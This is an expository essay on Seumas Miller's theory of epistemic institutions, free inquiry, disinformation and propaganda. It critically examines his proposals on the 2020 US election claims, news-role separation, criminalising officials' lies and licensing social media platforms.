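# Seumas Miller on epistemic institutions, propaganda and disinformation online

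## Miller's starting point: institutions that seek knowledge and the right to free inquiry

Seumas Miller is a philosopher who writes about social institutions and the responsibility people share for what they do together. He is a professor at Charles Sturt University in Canberra and holds research posts at Oxford and TU Delft. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies credits him with 22 books, on subjects that include corruption and the use of lethal force by police. Since 2020 he has applied this work to the question of what a liberal democracy may do about the great deal of propaganda and deliberate falsehood on social media. It has reason to resist both, but it also owes its citizens freedom of political speech.

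Miller first answered this question in a 2020 book chapter. Miller (2023), in *Cognitive warfare*, extended the discussion to hostile states that try to change how a whole foreign population thinks. Miller and Bossomaier (2024) give the longest treatment in the third chapter of *Cybersecurity, Ethics, and Collective Responsibility*. Miller argues that democracies should strengthen institutions that seek knowledge, such as news organisations, universities and schools, and should regulate the platforms. His argument starts from his views on what institutions are for and why speech should be free.

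### What institutions are for

By an institution Miller means an organisation, or a system of organisations, that plays a central part in a society and keeps reproducing itself: a police force, say, or a university. It consists of people in roles. Tasks and rules define each role, and most roles are useless unless somebody fills the others. A sociologist could accept all of this. Miller adds a claim about purpose: each institution ought to provide some collective good, a benefit that people produce jointly, and that good is what justifies having the institution at all. Police forces provide security, universities provide knowledge and understanding. (Economists use "public good" for something nobody can be kept from enjoying, which is a different idea.)

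The theory concerns what institutions should do, which often differs from what they actually do. Miller and Bossomaier illustrate this with housing. If the purpose of a housing market is to provide a steady supply of decent, reasonably priced homes rather than wealth for existing homeowners, governments should regulate it accordingly, for instance by making speculation less attractive. They likewise consider a news outlet that runs only sensational stories dysfunctional, even if it is very profitable.

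Miller's account of what an institution is for rests partly on the claim that many collective goods fulfil moral rights people already have, such as rights to security or education. He also requires that a theory of an institution be one that people could implement. These conditions rule out some accounts of an institution's purpose, but they probably don't determine the purpose of something as new as a social media platform, whose users want quite different things from it.

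### Seeking knowledge together

The basic unit of the theory is the joint action, in which several people each act for the sake of an end that they will reach only if all or most of them do their part. Two people dancing together and a crew building a house are examples. Miller calls the shared aim a collective end. In *Epistemic institutions*, Miller (2022) defines it as an end that each of the individuals has, rather than one that belongs to the group.

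A joint *epistemic* action is a joint action whose defining aim is knowledge. Unlike builders, who know roughly what the house will look like before they start, the participants don't know in advance what the result will be. Detectives hunting an unidentified killer cannot share the aim of proving that it was Peter Sutcliffe, because they don't yet know that it was. Their aim is to find out who did it. So a person who has fixed the answer beforehand isn't really taking part, even if he attends every meeting.

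Miller thinks even a plain assertion has this structure. The speaker judges that something is true and says it, and the hearer trusts the speaker and comes to the same judgement. If all goes well, they share a true belief, and each knows the other holds it. A lie is still an assertion, but it defeats the purpose of assertion.

Miller and Bossomaier give Wikipedia as an example of large-scale joint epistemic action. Anyone can add to an article or correct it, and the result depends on what many people know. On Miller's analysis, this is joint action because contributors aim at an accurate article and count on others to supply and check the rest. They may each think of this aim differently, since Miller requires only that their ends overlap. By this test, a publicist who edits her employer's entry to hide a scandal is not part of the joint action, even though she uses the same software as everyone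 else.

Joint actions can be layered, as they are in a newsroom. Suppose a group of reporters sets out to establish whether a minister took a bribe. Editors and lawyers then test the reporters' findings, and others write them up and publish them. Each group performs a joint action with its own aim, and together these make up a larger joint action, whose aim is for the public to know whether the minister took the bribe. Miller's own example of this layering is the Human Genome Project, in which hundreds of scientists at some 20 universities and research centres worked from about 1988 to 2001, each contributing a fragment of the map.

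Miller defines an epistemic institution as one that has acquiring or spreading knowledge as a principal purpose. Examples are schools, universities, news organisations, think tanks and intelligence agencies. Every institution needs some knowledge, so Miller contrasts these with Toyota. Toyota does research on electric cars, but it could buy that research from someone else and still be a car maker, whereas a university that bought all its research would no longer be a university. Universities chiefly produce new, expert knowledge, while news organisations mostly make public what somebody already knows and may be hiding.

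It is less clear whether institutions that only spread knowledge count as epistemic. The 2024 definition includes them, but in a note to the 2022 paper Miller says that news companies that only pass on what others have found are "not so much epistemic institutions as disseminating institutions", and he likens them to social media providers. Many news sites would fit that description. This matters because he looks to the news media to correct what the platforms spread.

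Epistemic norms, the shared standards for seeking and telling the truth based on evidence, hold all this together. Miller thinks that these norms consist partly of social approval and disapproval, which makes them easy to damage. People have more to lose by being honest when others answer them with lies, and they can't single out a liar for disapproval when they don't know who the liar is.

Miller also makes a stronger demand on people who work in epistemic institutions. In his lecture slides *Epistemic Institutional Roles and Truth-Telling*, he considers the objection that journalists value truth as a means, because voters need it, and replies that truth must also be an end in itself for them. A reporter who cared about truth only for its effects would abandon it when a falsehood had better effects, and readers could no longer rely on her. Miller calls the corresponding vice institutional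 overreach. A journalist who plays down an awkward fact to help a good cause has taken over a decision that belongs to her readers. The argument shows that journalists need a commitment to truth that holds whatever cause they support. Whether that makes truth an end in itself, or just something a sensible profession never gives up, seems to make little practical difference.

*Seumas Miller on Knowing-How and Joint Abilities* (Cath, 2020) replies to a companion paper in which Miller extends the theory to practical skill, the kind of knowledge a surgical team has. Miller notes that people who disagree with him about the nature of such knowledge could still accept many, if not all, of his claims about epistemic institutions, so the exchange matters little here.

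### Who is responsible when an organisation acts

Miller understands collective responsibility as moral responsibility that individuals hold jointly. Suppose that five reporters and editors publish a false accusation that they should have checked. Each is responsible for his or her own part and, jointly with the other four, for the accusation's publication. In his view, the newspaper itself bears no separate blame.

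On this account, someone who shared the aim but fell short through no fault of her own still shares responsibility for the result. But if she slacked off, knowing the others would manage without her, she gets no credit for their success. Large numbers of people can also share responsibility. Miller and Bossomaier give the example of political campaigns funded by donations of a few dollars, where each donor can aim at the total while giving a tiny part of it, and then has a small share of the responsibility.

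Miller leaves organisations out because they have no minds. Without beliefs or intentions, they cannot be moral agents, so they have no moral rights or duties, though the law may give them legal ones. He distinguishes natural rights, which people have simply as human beings, from institutional rights, which come with a role. Freedom of speech is a natural right, while freedom of the press is an institutional right that belongs to journalists, not to the companies that employ them. Press freedom derives partly from freedom of speech and partly from the purpose of journalism, and is typically the weaker right. A chief executive may say what she likes as a citizen, but she has no moral right to use the company's mailing list to do it. Miller and Bossomaier complain that American law has favoured organisations by giving their speech the same protection as that of individuals.

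Many philosophers think groups can have minds in some sense, and a good puzzle supports their view. Three editors agree to publish a story only if it passes three tests, and they decide by majority vote whether it passes each one.

| | Source reliable? | Documents genuine? | In the public interest? | Publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor A | yes | yes | no | no |
| Editor B | yes | no | yes | no |
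| Editor C | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority on each test | yes | yes | yes | **yes** |

The paper publishes for three reasons, although none of its editors thinks it should. Christian List and Philip Pettit, among others, have used puzzles of this kind to argue that the group itself reasons and judges. Miller answers with what he calls a joint institutional mechanism. People who vote in an election, including those on the losing side, share the aim that whoever gets enough votes takes office. Similarly, the three editors share the aim that the outcome of their procedure should stand. The result in the table can then be explained without supposing that the group has a mind of its own.

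That seems a fair account of why the result binds them, and of why the editors, who chose the procedure and kept to it, are to blame if the story is false. It explains belief less well. When people say that a company knew its product was dangerous, or lied about it, they seem to mean more than that some employee did. Miller calls such talk a manner of speaking. On his view, some human being wrote the press release, and by convention everyone else may treat the company as if it had made the assertion. *Bratman on institutional agency* takes the other side. It argues that Michael Bratman, who tries to build institutional agents out of facts about individuals, fails to capture features of institutional belief and action that moral judgement of institutions depends on. If that is right, Miller's position is weaker than Bratman's, since Miller gives up institutional agents altogether.

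Miller's view also has a practical drawback. Miller and Bossomaier grant that a newsreader who reads out falsehoods for an employer may bear much less responsibility than someone speaking for himself. If the same holds for most people in a large company, there could be very little moral blame to assign for a serious harm. Miller can still say that the company is legally liable and that managers bear a larger share of the blame than newsreaders. His view also has the advantage that nobody can escape responsibility by blaming the firm.

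### The argument from Mill

Miller gives two arguments for free communication. The first comes from John Stuart Mill, who held that if people suppress an idea they may be suppressing the true one. Miller puts it like this:

1. Free communication is necessary for rational inquiry.
2. Rational inquiry is necessary for knowledge.
3. So free communication is necessary for knowledge.

The conclusion follows, and the second premise is plausible for complicated public questions, though not for knowing that one has a toothache. The first premise needs support, and Miller offers three considerations. First, inquiry requires a range of views held by different people. Second, it requires plenty of evidence for and against those views, from different sources. Third, there is no single infallible and reliable authority that could settle the matter instead.

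The first premise is false as a claim about all research. Soviet physicists and mathematicians did first-rate work in a state that censored nearly everything. Intelligence agencies, which Miller counts as epistemic institutions, are another counterexample, because they circulate their findings on a need-to-know basis. Miller doesn't discuss censored research, but it helps that he limits his argument to political ideas, which people have to work through in public, and to collective knowledge, roughly the kind that members of a population share. Even if a secret service knows why a war started, the public doesn't know until somebody tells them.

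People can, however, learn from what they are told even when communication is not free. A government could in principle broadcast only truths to a silent population, which would learn a lot. The third consideration, that no authority is infallible, rules this out, and the argument seems to depend mostly on it. Soviet genetics is the usual illustration. The state backed Trofim Lysenko's rejection of Mendelian inheritance, his critics lost their posts, and the error stood for decades. A safer version of the premise would therefore be that inquiry is unreliable without free communication wherever powerful people care about the answer, as they nearly always do with political questions.

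Miller and Bossomaier acknowledge two limits to this argument. Free communication may be necessary for inquiry but not sufficient, and they think the internet now has a lot of free communication and little inquiry. The argument also treats free inquiry as valuable because it leads to knowledge, so it would count in favour of a restriction shown to leave the public knowing more. Miller wants free inquiry to have stronger protection than this argument provides.

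### The neo-Kantian argument

The second argument, which he connects loosely with Immanuel Kant, is meant to supply it:

1. People have a basic moral right to engage freely in rational inquiry.
2. That right is chiefly a right to seek the truth by reasoning with others.
3. So people have a basic moral right to seek the truth by reasoning with others.

Calling the right "basic" means that it doesn't derive from some other right or benefit, and that it can in principle outweigh collective goals such as economic growth. Rational inquiry here covers ordinary political argument as well as science. In defending the second premise, Miller argues that to inquire is to aim at truth, so an inquiry is defective if the inquirer would settle for a useful falsehood. He also argues that people test their views by talking to each other. The right is therefore unusual in that individuals hold it but can't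 exercise it alone.

Miller and Bossomaier don't defend the first premise in this way. They say that the argument "begins with" it, compare it with the right to life, and later ask the reader to grant the conclusion. They also say openly that they have already assumed the wider freedom of communication to be a basic right. So the argument won't persuade anyone who doubts that there are basic rights, or who thinks free inquiry matters only for its results. It does clarify what the right involves for people who already accept it. They may think of it as a private entitlement to think and speak as they please. Miller's version is a right to take part in something with other people, and it has a purpose. The second premise makes this real change to how the right is understood, but the argument still depends on the first for its moral force.

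### Why most lies stay legal

Miller accepts that if the right to free inquiry protects people who are seeking the truth, it does not protect liars. He says there is no moral right to lie, deceive or manipulate. But he also says that governments should generally not make lying a crime. The exceptions include perjury, fraud and incitement to violence, and defamation law lets the victims of some lies sue. He would add a narrow offence for certain lies by public officials.

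Miller's explanation is that the right to communicate implies this restraint. This must be the wider right, the freedom to tell one's fellow citizens whatever one likes within moral limits, because the right to inquire doesn't extend that far. Miller assumed this wider right. He adds that other methods can sometimes counter repugnant speech and that online bans are hard to enforce, but neither of these practical points quite explains why a liar whom the police could easily catch should go free.

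The argument from Mill contains a better answer than Miller's own. If no authority is infallible, none can be trusted to distinguish lies from honest mistakes across all of politics, and people who are merely unsure of their facts will keep quiet for fear of prosecution. On this view, the law tolerates liars to protect everyone else's speech. This would also explain why perjury and fraud are exceptions, since they concern fairly definite statements and courts have procedures for establishing what the speaker knew.

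### What democracies should do about it

In 2020 Miller drew three political conclusions from the right to seek truth with others. First, governments should respect this right and help citizens develop the ability to exercise it. Second, governments should secure it in epistemic institutions, especially universities and the press. Third, they should ensure that public discussion follows the norms of evidence-based truth telling, with allowances for children and for casual talk among friends.

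The 2024 book adds a shared public forum that most citizens should use regularly and where all the main political actors should speak. People should be able to reconcile their policies, if not their philosophies, through discussion there. Miller and Bossomaier accept that a private company may own the forum, and they mention Twitter. But they compare it with the Agora of ancient Athens and hold that owning it gives nobody a greater right to speak there or a right to decide who else may. They contrast it with a politics of separate spheres in which people hear only from their own side. The forum also needs what they call a shared epistemic background, meaning that citizens' beliefs about the relevant facts overlap a good deal.

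This goes further than the right seems to support. A right to reason with others is only a right to reason with those who are willing, so a citizen who prefers to talk politics with six like-minded friends violates nobody's rights. A government can keep a forum open and stop its owner from shutting people out, but it can't make people attend, let alone agree on the facts. The case for the forum is stronger if it rests on Mill's argument that inquiry needs opposing views and evidence from different sources, since people in separate spheres don't get them.

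The government's duty to ensure that public discussion follows epistemic norms raises a similar difficulty, since the government must also leave most lies legal. To resolve this, Miller relies heavily on social disapproval, with schools teaching people to reason and journalists exposing those who deceive. This can work only if much of the public believes the journalists.

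## False claims about the 2020 US election: what counts as disinformation and who should answer it

Donald Trump lost the 2020 presidential election and has claimed ever since that massive fraud deprived him of victory. Miller and Bossomaier repeatedly use this claim as an example of computational propaganda, their term for politically motivated disinformation, hate speech and ideology that people spread by digital means. They see the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021 as the culmination of such propaganda in the United States. The claim is a good test of Miller's definitions because there is little doubt that it is false. Recounts and dozens of court cases turned up nothing that could have changed the result. It is harder to say how to classify the people who made the claim, and who is in a position to answer them.

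### What the speaker believes

Miller uses "disinformation" and "fake news" for the same thing: false news that its originator does not believe. Misinformation is also false, but the person spreading it believes it, so the same sentence can be either, depending on who says it.

Suppose three people publicly claim that voting machines switched votes from Trump to Biden. A campaign lawyer has read a report showing that the machines worked properly, so she is lying, and her statement is disinformation. A talk-show host doesn't know whether the story is true and hasn't tried to find out. Miller counts his statement as disinformation too, because anyone who presents something as news presents it as true. A retired engineer is spreading misinformation, because he spent a week studying the results, made a mistake and came to believe the claim.

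Miller seems right to put the host in the same category as the lawyer, because someone who would say the same thing whatever the facts were gives his listeners no more reason to believe him than a liar does. But the engineer's category is too broad, because it includes both people who make an honest mistake and people who refuse to look at the recount.

Another problem arises when other people repeat the claim. Suppose the lawyer sees the engineer's post, knows that it is wrong and reads it out on television. The claim isn't disinformation, because the engineer who originated it believed it, but it isn't misinformation either, because the lawyer spreading it doesn't. If a voter believes the lawyer's own lie and shares it, the lie is both. Miller could avoid this by classifying each statement by the beliefs of whoever makes it, which would fit his view that responsibility always rests with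 individuals.

The definition also leaves out news that is true but misleading. Imagine a broadcaster who accurately reports that an early count in one county gave Biden several thousand votes that belonged to Trump, but doesn't mention that officials corrected the mistake the next day. Viewers will probably conclude that something was wrong with the election. Godber and Origgi (2023), in *Telling Propaganda from Legitimate Political Persuasion*, give a real example from the pandemic. Trump correctly said that deaths were at half the level of an earlier peak, but they had doubled in a month. Godber and Origgi think much propaganda takes this form. Miller acknowledges that propagandists use half-truths, but he has to deal with them under the heading of propaganda.

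### Rival definitions of propaganda

In a 2019 talk at the University of Oxford, Miller defined political propaganda as public communication in the service of a political ideology. By 2024 he and Bossomaier said only that political propaganda frequently serves a political ideology, which leaves open what counts as political propaganda when it doesn't.

In 2002, the philosopher Sheryl Tuttle Ross defined propaganda more fully, as a message that is flawed as a source of knowledge and is used to persuade a large group on behalf of a political organisation or cause. The message may be false, misleading or unwarranted. *The Defectiveness of Propaganda* defends this definition and gives the example of a national news service that reports a battle with light losses and omits one with heavy losses.

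The paper adds two conditions. First, the persuasion must serve direct political ends. Without this condition, a ministry that had schools teach Newton's physics, which Einstein's has superseded, would be producing propaganda. Second, the propagandist must have known that the message was defective, or should have known. This covers a Nazi who sincerely believes his antisemitic poster, but not a politician who carefully studies the best climate science of 2022 and repeats a prediction that researchers overturn in 2087.

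Here is how the two approaches classify claims of election fraud that someone makes for political ends:

| The speaker | Miller | Ross's definition, as revised |
|---|---|---|
| knows the claim is false | disinformation | propaganda |
| doesn't care whether it is true | disinformation | propaganda |
| believes it but should know better | misinformation | propaganda |
| believes it after checking carefully | misinformation | not propaganda |
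| arranges true facts to mislead | neither | propaganda |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Miller, who could also call the third and fifth speakers propagandists if they were serving an ideology. But "should have known" is a useful addition because it allows criticism of a speaker whose beliefs nobody can establish. It is much easier to apply to a president, who can ask the Justice Department what it has found, than to a voter who trusts the president. Godber and Origgi object that Ross's idea of a defective message is too vague and would fit many messages that aren't propaganda. The added conditions help, but somebody still has to decide what counts as misleading.

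Jason Stanley's 2015 book, as Godber and Origgi summarise it, instead describes a kind of propaganda that presents itself as serving an ideal while tending to erode it. His example is the use of political equality to justify laws that make it harder to vote. The campaign against the 2020 result fits this description, since people invoked fair elections to demand that officials throw out the result of a fair election. Stanley's account explains better than Miller's definitions why the claim was so damaging. But applying it still requires finding out what happened, because if there had been enough fraud to change the result, the same slogans would have defended the ideal.

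### Ideology, quasi-ideology and groupthink

Miller defines hate speech as speech that incites hatred against a group, or that the speaker intends to incite such hatred and that has a reasonable chance of doing so. The speaker cares about the truth only if it helps achieve this aim. "Trump won" isn't hate speech on this definition. A claim that immigrants voted illegally in huge numbers might be, even in moderate language, if the speaker aimed it at people already hostile to immigrants. Miller and Bossomaier discuss a similar speech that calls immigrants criminals, and they think the law might still have to allow it.

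They set four main conditions for a political ideology:

- It is a connected set of beliefs that rests on a theory, or at least a pseudo-theory.
- A community shares it, and an organisation keeps its members to the correct version.
- It exists to serve a political purpose.
- People did not come to hold it, ultimately, because the world is as they believe it to be.

National Socialism and Maoism are examples of ideologies. A quasi-ideology has the same kind of purpose and origin but no theory, and often no organisation. Miller and Bossomaier cite the Proud Boys on the right and Antifa on the left. Single-issue groupthink is narrower still. Miller and Bossomaier's main example is opposition to vaccines, which they think people maintain because of anxiety, self-interest and pressure from others rather than evidence.

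The belief that fraud decided the 2020 election, held on its own, would be groupthink if anger and like-minded friends sustain it. When someone holds it as part of QAnon, the conspiracy theory in which a "Deep State" controls the world, it belongs to a quasi-ideology. Miller and Bossomaier admit that the boundary is loose, since some of their quasi-ideologies also concern a single issue. They expect both kinds of belief to be unstable and probably short-lived. The belief that Trump won in 2020 seems to have lasted longer than that, perhaps because a president who keeps repeating it sustains it much as an organisation would.

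The condition about origins is too broad. Nobody can hold a false belief because the world is that way, so every false political belief meets the condition, including honest mistakes. Miller and Bossomaier suggest a better test in a footnote, where they say that people in the grip of an ideology will abandon the truth when it stops serving their motives. Two people might both have suspected fraud in November 2020, but one changed her mind after the recounts, while the other decided that the people doing the recounts must be part of the plot. The test depends on how people respond to evidence, which others can at least partly observe.

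It seems possible for a neutral judge to apply the term "quasi-ideology" to false claims about the election, because there are ballots to count and courts that examine complaints. Some of the other examples in the 2024 book are much harder to judge neutrally. Miller and Bossomaier list, in a single sentence, two beliefs on which quasi-ideologies rest: that certain races have very low intelligence for biological reasons, and that being a man or a woman is essentially a matter of subjective preference. They also list lesbian separatism and the "Queer Nation" alongside the Third Reich and the Caliphate as false or fanciful ideas.

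People can agree on all the biology and still disagree about how a society should use the word "woman". Many who favour recognising gender identity would also deny that they think it is a preference. Separatism is an aim, and aims are not true or false, although Miller insists that ideologies consist of beliefs and claims that are true or false. A judge who had to rule on these examples would be taking a political side. The label may help a historian understand a movement, but it would be a bad basis for a legal decision.

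### Propaganda as a parasite

In the Oxford talk, Miller imagined a world where everybody lied and everybody knew it. Nobody would bother to listen, so nobody could deceive anyone. He calls propagandists parasites because they depend on other people keeping to epistemic norms and weaken those norms by breaking them. The people who challenged the 2020 result went to court with sworn statements and expert reports, which impress people because such documents are usually reliable.

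Godber and Origgi describe one tactic that fits this picture less well. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, called it "flooding the zone". It means putting out so many contradictory falsehoods that people give up trying to find out what is true. Nobody has to believe any of them, so it could work even where there is little trust left to exploit.

Miller also classes propaganda as institutional corruption, because it damages the norms that institutions such as the press depend on and may then damage the institutions themselves. Miller and Bossomaier describe how this can happen to people whose job is to find things out, such as reporters. Those anxious to please an owner first publish something misleading because it is expedient at the time. Eventually they collect only the facts that suit them and largely stop looking for the truth.

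On this account, a propagandist claims to be following the evidence, so critics who can show that he isn't can accuse him of dishonesty as well as error. Miller expects this to work better than correction, because people disapprove of dishonesty more strongly than of mistakes. He requires the accusers to be independent and credible, and the accusation to be demonstrably true. He rejects answering propaganda with propaganda, as some Democrats tried to do in a Senate election in Alabama, because a democracy that does this gives up its own commitment to truth.

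Miller and Bossomaier offer no evidence that accusations of dishonesty change more minds than corrections do, and there are reasons to doubt it in this case. Many people who think Trump won are sincere, and calling them dishonest would be false as well as insulting. Miller and Bossomaier partly allow for this by including self-deception, but self-deception is very hard to prove. They say that counter-messaging may have little effect on people who already feel alienated from liberal democracy, and that governments should address those people's justified grievances. An accusation of dishonesty from a journalist these people distrust seems unlikely to do better.

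### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Miller says schools and universities should teach the skills and habits of rational inquiry so that fewer people fall for propaganda. Some experimental work supports a modest version of this. Godber and Origgi describe a 2020 study by Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues, who exposed people to weakened doses of manipulation techniques on a simulated social media platform, much as a vaccine exposes people to a weakened virus. The results suggested that people can build resistance to the techniques themselves, rather than just to particular false stories.

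That would be valuable before an election, when nobody knows which false stories will appear. Officials could use a similar method by warning voters that postal votes often take longer to count, that the lead may therefore change overnight, and that somebody will probably call this fraud. But people who resist a technique in a simulation may still accept a claim that their own party's leader repeats for years. A proper test of such teaching would also measure whether people still accept true stories. A course that made pupils suspicious of everything would help them reject false claims about the election, but it would also make them distrust the reporters who refuted those claims.

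It is also unclear whether this is the kind of education Miller wants. Godber and Origgi class it as paternalistic persuasion because it is meant to benefit the people it persuades. It also works partly below the level of reasoning, but they think it legitimate because it helps people engage with the facts. Miller could probably accept it on those terms, but it teaches people to be on their guard, which is only a small part of learning to reason with others.

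### Fox News and the separation of roles

Dominion, a company that makes voting technology, sued Fox News for defamation over the claim that it had rigged the 2020 election. Fox settled for about $800 million. Miller and Bossomaier take the case as a reason to insist on separate roles within news organisations, by regulation if necessary:

- Owners look after the business and have no influence over news or comment.
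- Editors are independent of owners.
- Investigative reporters, with enough money and time to do their work, keep news distinct from comment.
- Commentators on the company's payroll, such as Fox's Sean Hannity, have less prominence and influence.
- Outside experts with a wide range of views provide much of the comment, along with members of the public who took part in events.

Keeping owners out of the newsroom is an old and good idea, but it would not remove every pressure. Miller and Bossomaier also mention audiences who want sensational stories. If viewers switch channels whenever a presenter says that Biden won, an independent editor faces the same pressure as an owner to avoid saying it.

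The rule about commentators is harder to defend. George Orwell was a paid columnist, and much of the best political argument has come from people paid by newspapers. Somebody would also have to decide which outside experts represent a wide enough range of views. Editors at a partisan channel can choose partisan experts, while leaving the choice to a regulator gives the government influence over political comment, which an independent press is supposed to prevent.

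Defamation law has an advantage here because it penalises particular false statements without changing anyone's job. But it protects only the reputations of people and companies. Dominion could sue because the story named it. A claim that unnamed people stuffed ballot boxes harms the public at least as much, but usually nobody can sue over it.

### The BBC's edited speech

Miller uses the BBC as his model of a good public communicator. It is independent of government and private companies, can afford serious reporting, and reaches a national and global audience that includes most influential people. He and Bossomaier add that it sometimes lacks objectivity, and they mention accusations of "woke" bias.

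A week before the 2024 election, the BBC broadcast the documentary *Trump: A Second Chance?*, which included part of Trump's speech to his supporters on 6 January 2021. Inquisitr's *Judge lets Trump's $10 billion defamation claim against BBC proceed* (2026) describes a 12-second clip that joined remarks Trump had made nearly 55 minutes apart. According to ABC News' *Judge allows Trump defamation case against BBC to proceed* (2026), the BBC acknowledged that the edit made him seem to be directly urging violence. The BBC apologised, and its head and top news executive resigned, but it denies that it defamed him. Trump sued for $10 billion. In November 2026, a federal judge in Florida let the defamation claim proceed, without ruling on its merits, and dismissed a second claim about unfair business practices.

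The clip is a difficult case for Miller's definitions because Trump said all of those words. But Miller says that news images purport to represent reality accurately, so he can count the clip as false. Whether it was disinformation then depends on whether its makers believed it gave a fair picture of the speech. The court will have to consider a similar question, because a public figure who sues for defamation in the United States must show that the publisher knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was. The judge has found only that Trump's complaint plausibly alleges this.

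The aftermath partly supports Miller. The BBC had to answer for the edit because everyone knew who had broadcast it, and two senior people lost their jobs. An anonymous account that posts a misleading clip faces no such consequences. But the case also shows how easily his remedy can fail. He wants trusted broadcasters to expose propagandists as dishonest, but this trusted broadcaster misrepresented the politician whose claims it most needed to examine. After the ruling Trump called the BBC "a terrible abuser of the truth". People who already distrust the BBC can now cite the edit when it reports, correctly, that he lost in 2020.

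### Should officials' lies be a crime?

Miller and Bossomaier doubt that Fox should face criminal charges, since it is a private company and its owner holds no public office, but they think the law might treat public officials differently. Their proposed offence would cover explicit false statements that an official makes deliberately, while in office or for some time afterwards, except in the legislature. The lie would also have to be massively amplified and do demonstrable, very serious harm to institutions. Their example is an official who repeatedly tells an audience of millions that an election was rigged, knowing it wasn't, and convinces millions of voters. They also say that the body running elections must itself be independent of the legislature and strictly accountable.

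Officials arguably should be treated differently. Miller holds that people have narrower rights when they speak in an institutional role than when they speak as private citizens, and officials can usually find out the facts. Courts already decide in perjury trials whether someone knew a statement was false.

The main objection is that governments could use the offence against their opponents. Some elections are rigged, and the people best placed to say so are often opposition politicians who hold office, such as mayors. A government that had rigged an election could prosecute them for lying about it. Even in an honest system, the winner of an election usually has some influence over prosecutors and the loser has none, so prosecutors would tend to charge losers. Miller's argument from Mill, that no authority is infallible, is especially strong when the authority is judging complaints about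 how it gained power. He and Bossomaier accept that free speech requires the law to permit some disinformation, and they say only that the offence "may well be" justifiable.

The offence would also fail to cover many of the officials it is meant for. It requires a deliberate lie, so an official who never looked at the evidence could escape, although Miller counts such a person's false claims as disinformation. An official could also avoid explicit falsehoods by saying only that many people have questions about the count in Detroit. Requiring massive amplification keeps the offence narrow, but it makes an official's guilt depend partly on how widely other people and platforms spread what he said.

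## Amplified and anonymous posts: Miller's plan to license social media platforms

A false claim about an election does little damage if only a few people see it. But one person with a few thousand automated accounts can make it look widely believed, and a platform's ranking system can show it to millions of people who never looked for it. Miller thinks governments may restrict this kind of amplification while leaving most speech alone. His plan would license the large platforms, create a public authority to set standards, and require every account holder to register.

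### Speaking and amplifying

Miller and Bossomaier hold that people have a moral right to communicate their political views, but not to amplify them with bots (software that posts automatically) or troll farms (organisations that pay many people to post on instruction). Nobody has a right to use fake accounts either, and platforms have no right to amplify disinformation or hate speech. So governments may ban fake accounts, though they should leave most lies legal.

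They give little argument for separating speech from amplification. People have always used machines and paid help to reach more listeners. A party that pays canvassers to repeat one message on ten thousand doorsteps also has many people working under its direction. The troll farm differs because its readers think they are hearing from many independent people, and reasonably take that as some evidence that the message is true. This difference justifies a ban on bots that pose as people, but not on an openly labelled bot that reposts a candidate's speeches.

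Miller points out in the 2023 article that modern media let everyone join a mass audience but let only a few people address one, so there ought to be a fair procedure for deciding who does. This suggests another argument, that somebody who buys 5,000 bots bypasses any such procedure. But the same argument would apply to somebody who buys television advertising, which his plan leaves alone.

### What a platform is for

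Miller and Bossomaier deny that owning a public forum gives anyone the right to decide what appears on it, though owners may argue that they paid for it. They think that how much an owner may decide depends on what the channel carries and how many voters it reaches, and that an owner who picked the speakers on a dominant platform would infringe other citizens' equal right to use it.

This is persuasive for a platform that most voters use, but much less so for a forum of 3,000 model railway enthusiasts, whose owner can surely ban politics. A lot therefore depends on which platforms count as dominant. Much of Miller's plan would also face a constitutional challenge in the US, where most of the big platforms are based. Miller and Bossomaier call it somewhat incoherent that US platforms escape liability for what users post while having a publisher's right to choose what to carry. But in *Moody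 v. NetChoice* (2024), a majority of the Supreme Court said that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices when it compiles a feed from other people's posts.

Miller and Bossomaier think profit is the reward that gets people to pursue an institution's purpose, not the purpose itself. They therefore reject the argument, which owners might also make, that a company exists to make money for its shareholders. They think the purpose of the social media industry is to provide a collective good with several parts: channels of communication open to all, a public forum for politics, and general compliance in that forum with the norms of evidence-based truth telling. Because the industry as a whole has to provide this good, several competing companies could do so, perhaps alongside a publicly funded one, provided the public didn't split into separate forums.

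They seem right that profit can't be a society's reason for wanting platforms, but it doesn't follow that the reason is political discussion. Someone who opens TikTok to watch cooking videos gets what she came for, even if the platform contributes nothing to democracy. Miller could say that once millions of people get their political news from a platform, the public has a stake in how it works, whatever its purpose. That would probably justify regulation without requiring anyone to accept his theory of institutions.

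### From publisher's liability to a register of users

In 2020 Miller compared platforms to telephone companies, which provide infrastructure and aren't responsible for what people say on calls. He thought that platforms could not be left to regulate content themselves unless they accepted a publisher's legal liability, and that an outside body should arguably do it at the platforms' expense. He also suggested breaking up the largest companies or turning them into public utilities.

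By 2024 he and Bossomaier put more weight on the fact that platforms select and rank what users see, which telephone companies don't do. The plan had also become much more specific:

- Platforms are legally liable for illegal posts, such as incitement to violence.
- Large platforms need a licence, which they can lose, and must be more open about their algorithms.
- An independent authority, created by law, sets minimum standards after a public debate. The model is Australia's eSafety Commissioner.
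- All account holders register with the authority in their own country, using a passport or driving licence. They can still post under a pseudonym, but police with a warrant can find out who they are if they break the law.
- People who post about public policy to very large audiences, for instance 100,000 followers, must do so under their own names.

In an Oxford handout based on the book, Miller adds that news organisations and universities should have a guaranteed place on the platforms. The platforms' advertising revenue would pay for this, and these organisations would be liable for their own content.

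The conditions of the licence vary between versions. In 2023 Miller made the licence depend on whether a platform's content meets the authority's minimum "epistemic and moral standards", but the conclusion of the 2024 book mentions only legal requirements. Under the 2023 version, a platform could risk its licence over posts that are false but lawful. A cautious company would then delete anything doubtful, even if the official rule on removal was narrow.

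### Three posts and the removal rule

Suppose an anonymous account posts that the health minister owns shares in a company she gave a contract to. Public records prove that she owns none. Forty people read the post. Then somebody uses 5,000 bots to push the same claim to two million people. The bots also push a post making the same claim about the transport minister, and this claim is true.

| | If a post must be both substandard and amplified | If illegitimate amplification is enough |
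|---|---|---|
| False claim, forty readers | stays | stays |
| False claim, pushed by bots | may come down | may come down |
| True claim, pushed by bots | stays | may come down |

The 2023 article and the handout support the first column. Under both, a lawful post is subject to removal only if it fails the minimum standards, for example because it is demonstrably false, and has also been illegitimately amplified. The main statement of the rule in the 2024 book adds "or is otherwise illegitimately amplified", which reads like a separate ground for removal. But Miller and Bossomaier later call amplification a "further necessary condition", and their conclusion requires both falsehood and amplification, so they probably intend the narrower rule.

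They should, because the wider rule would be easy to abuse. The transport minister's friends could get the true story removed by pointing bots at it themselves. Under the narrower rule, the authority could have the bots shut down and leave the post up.

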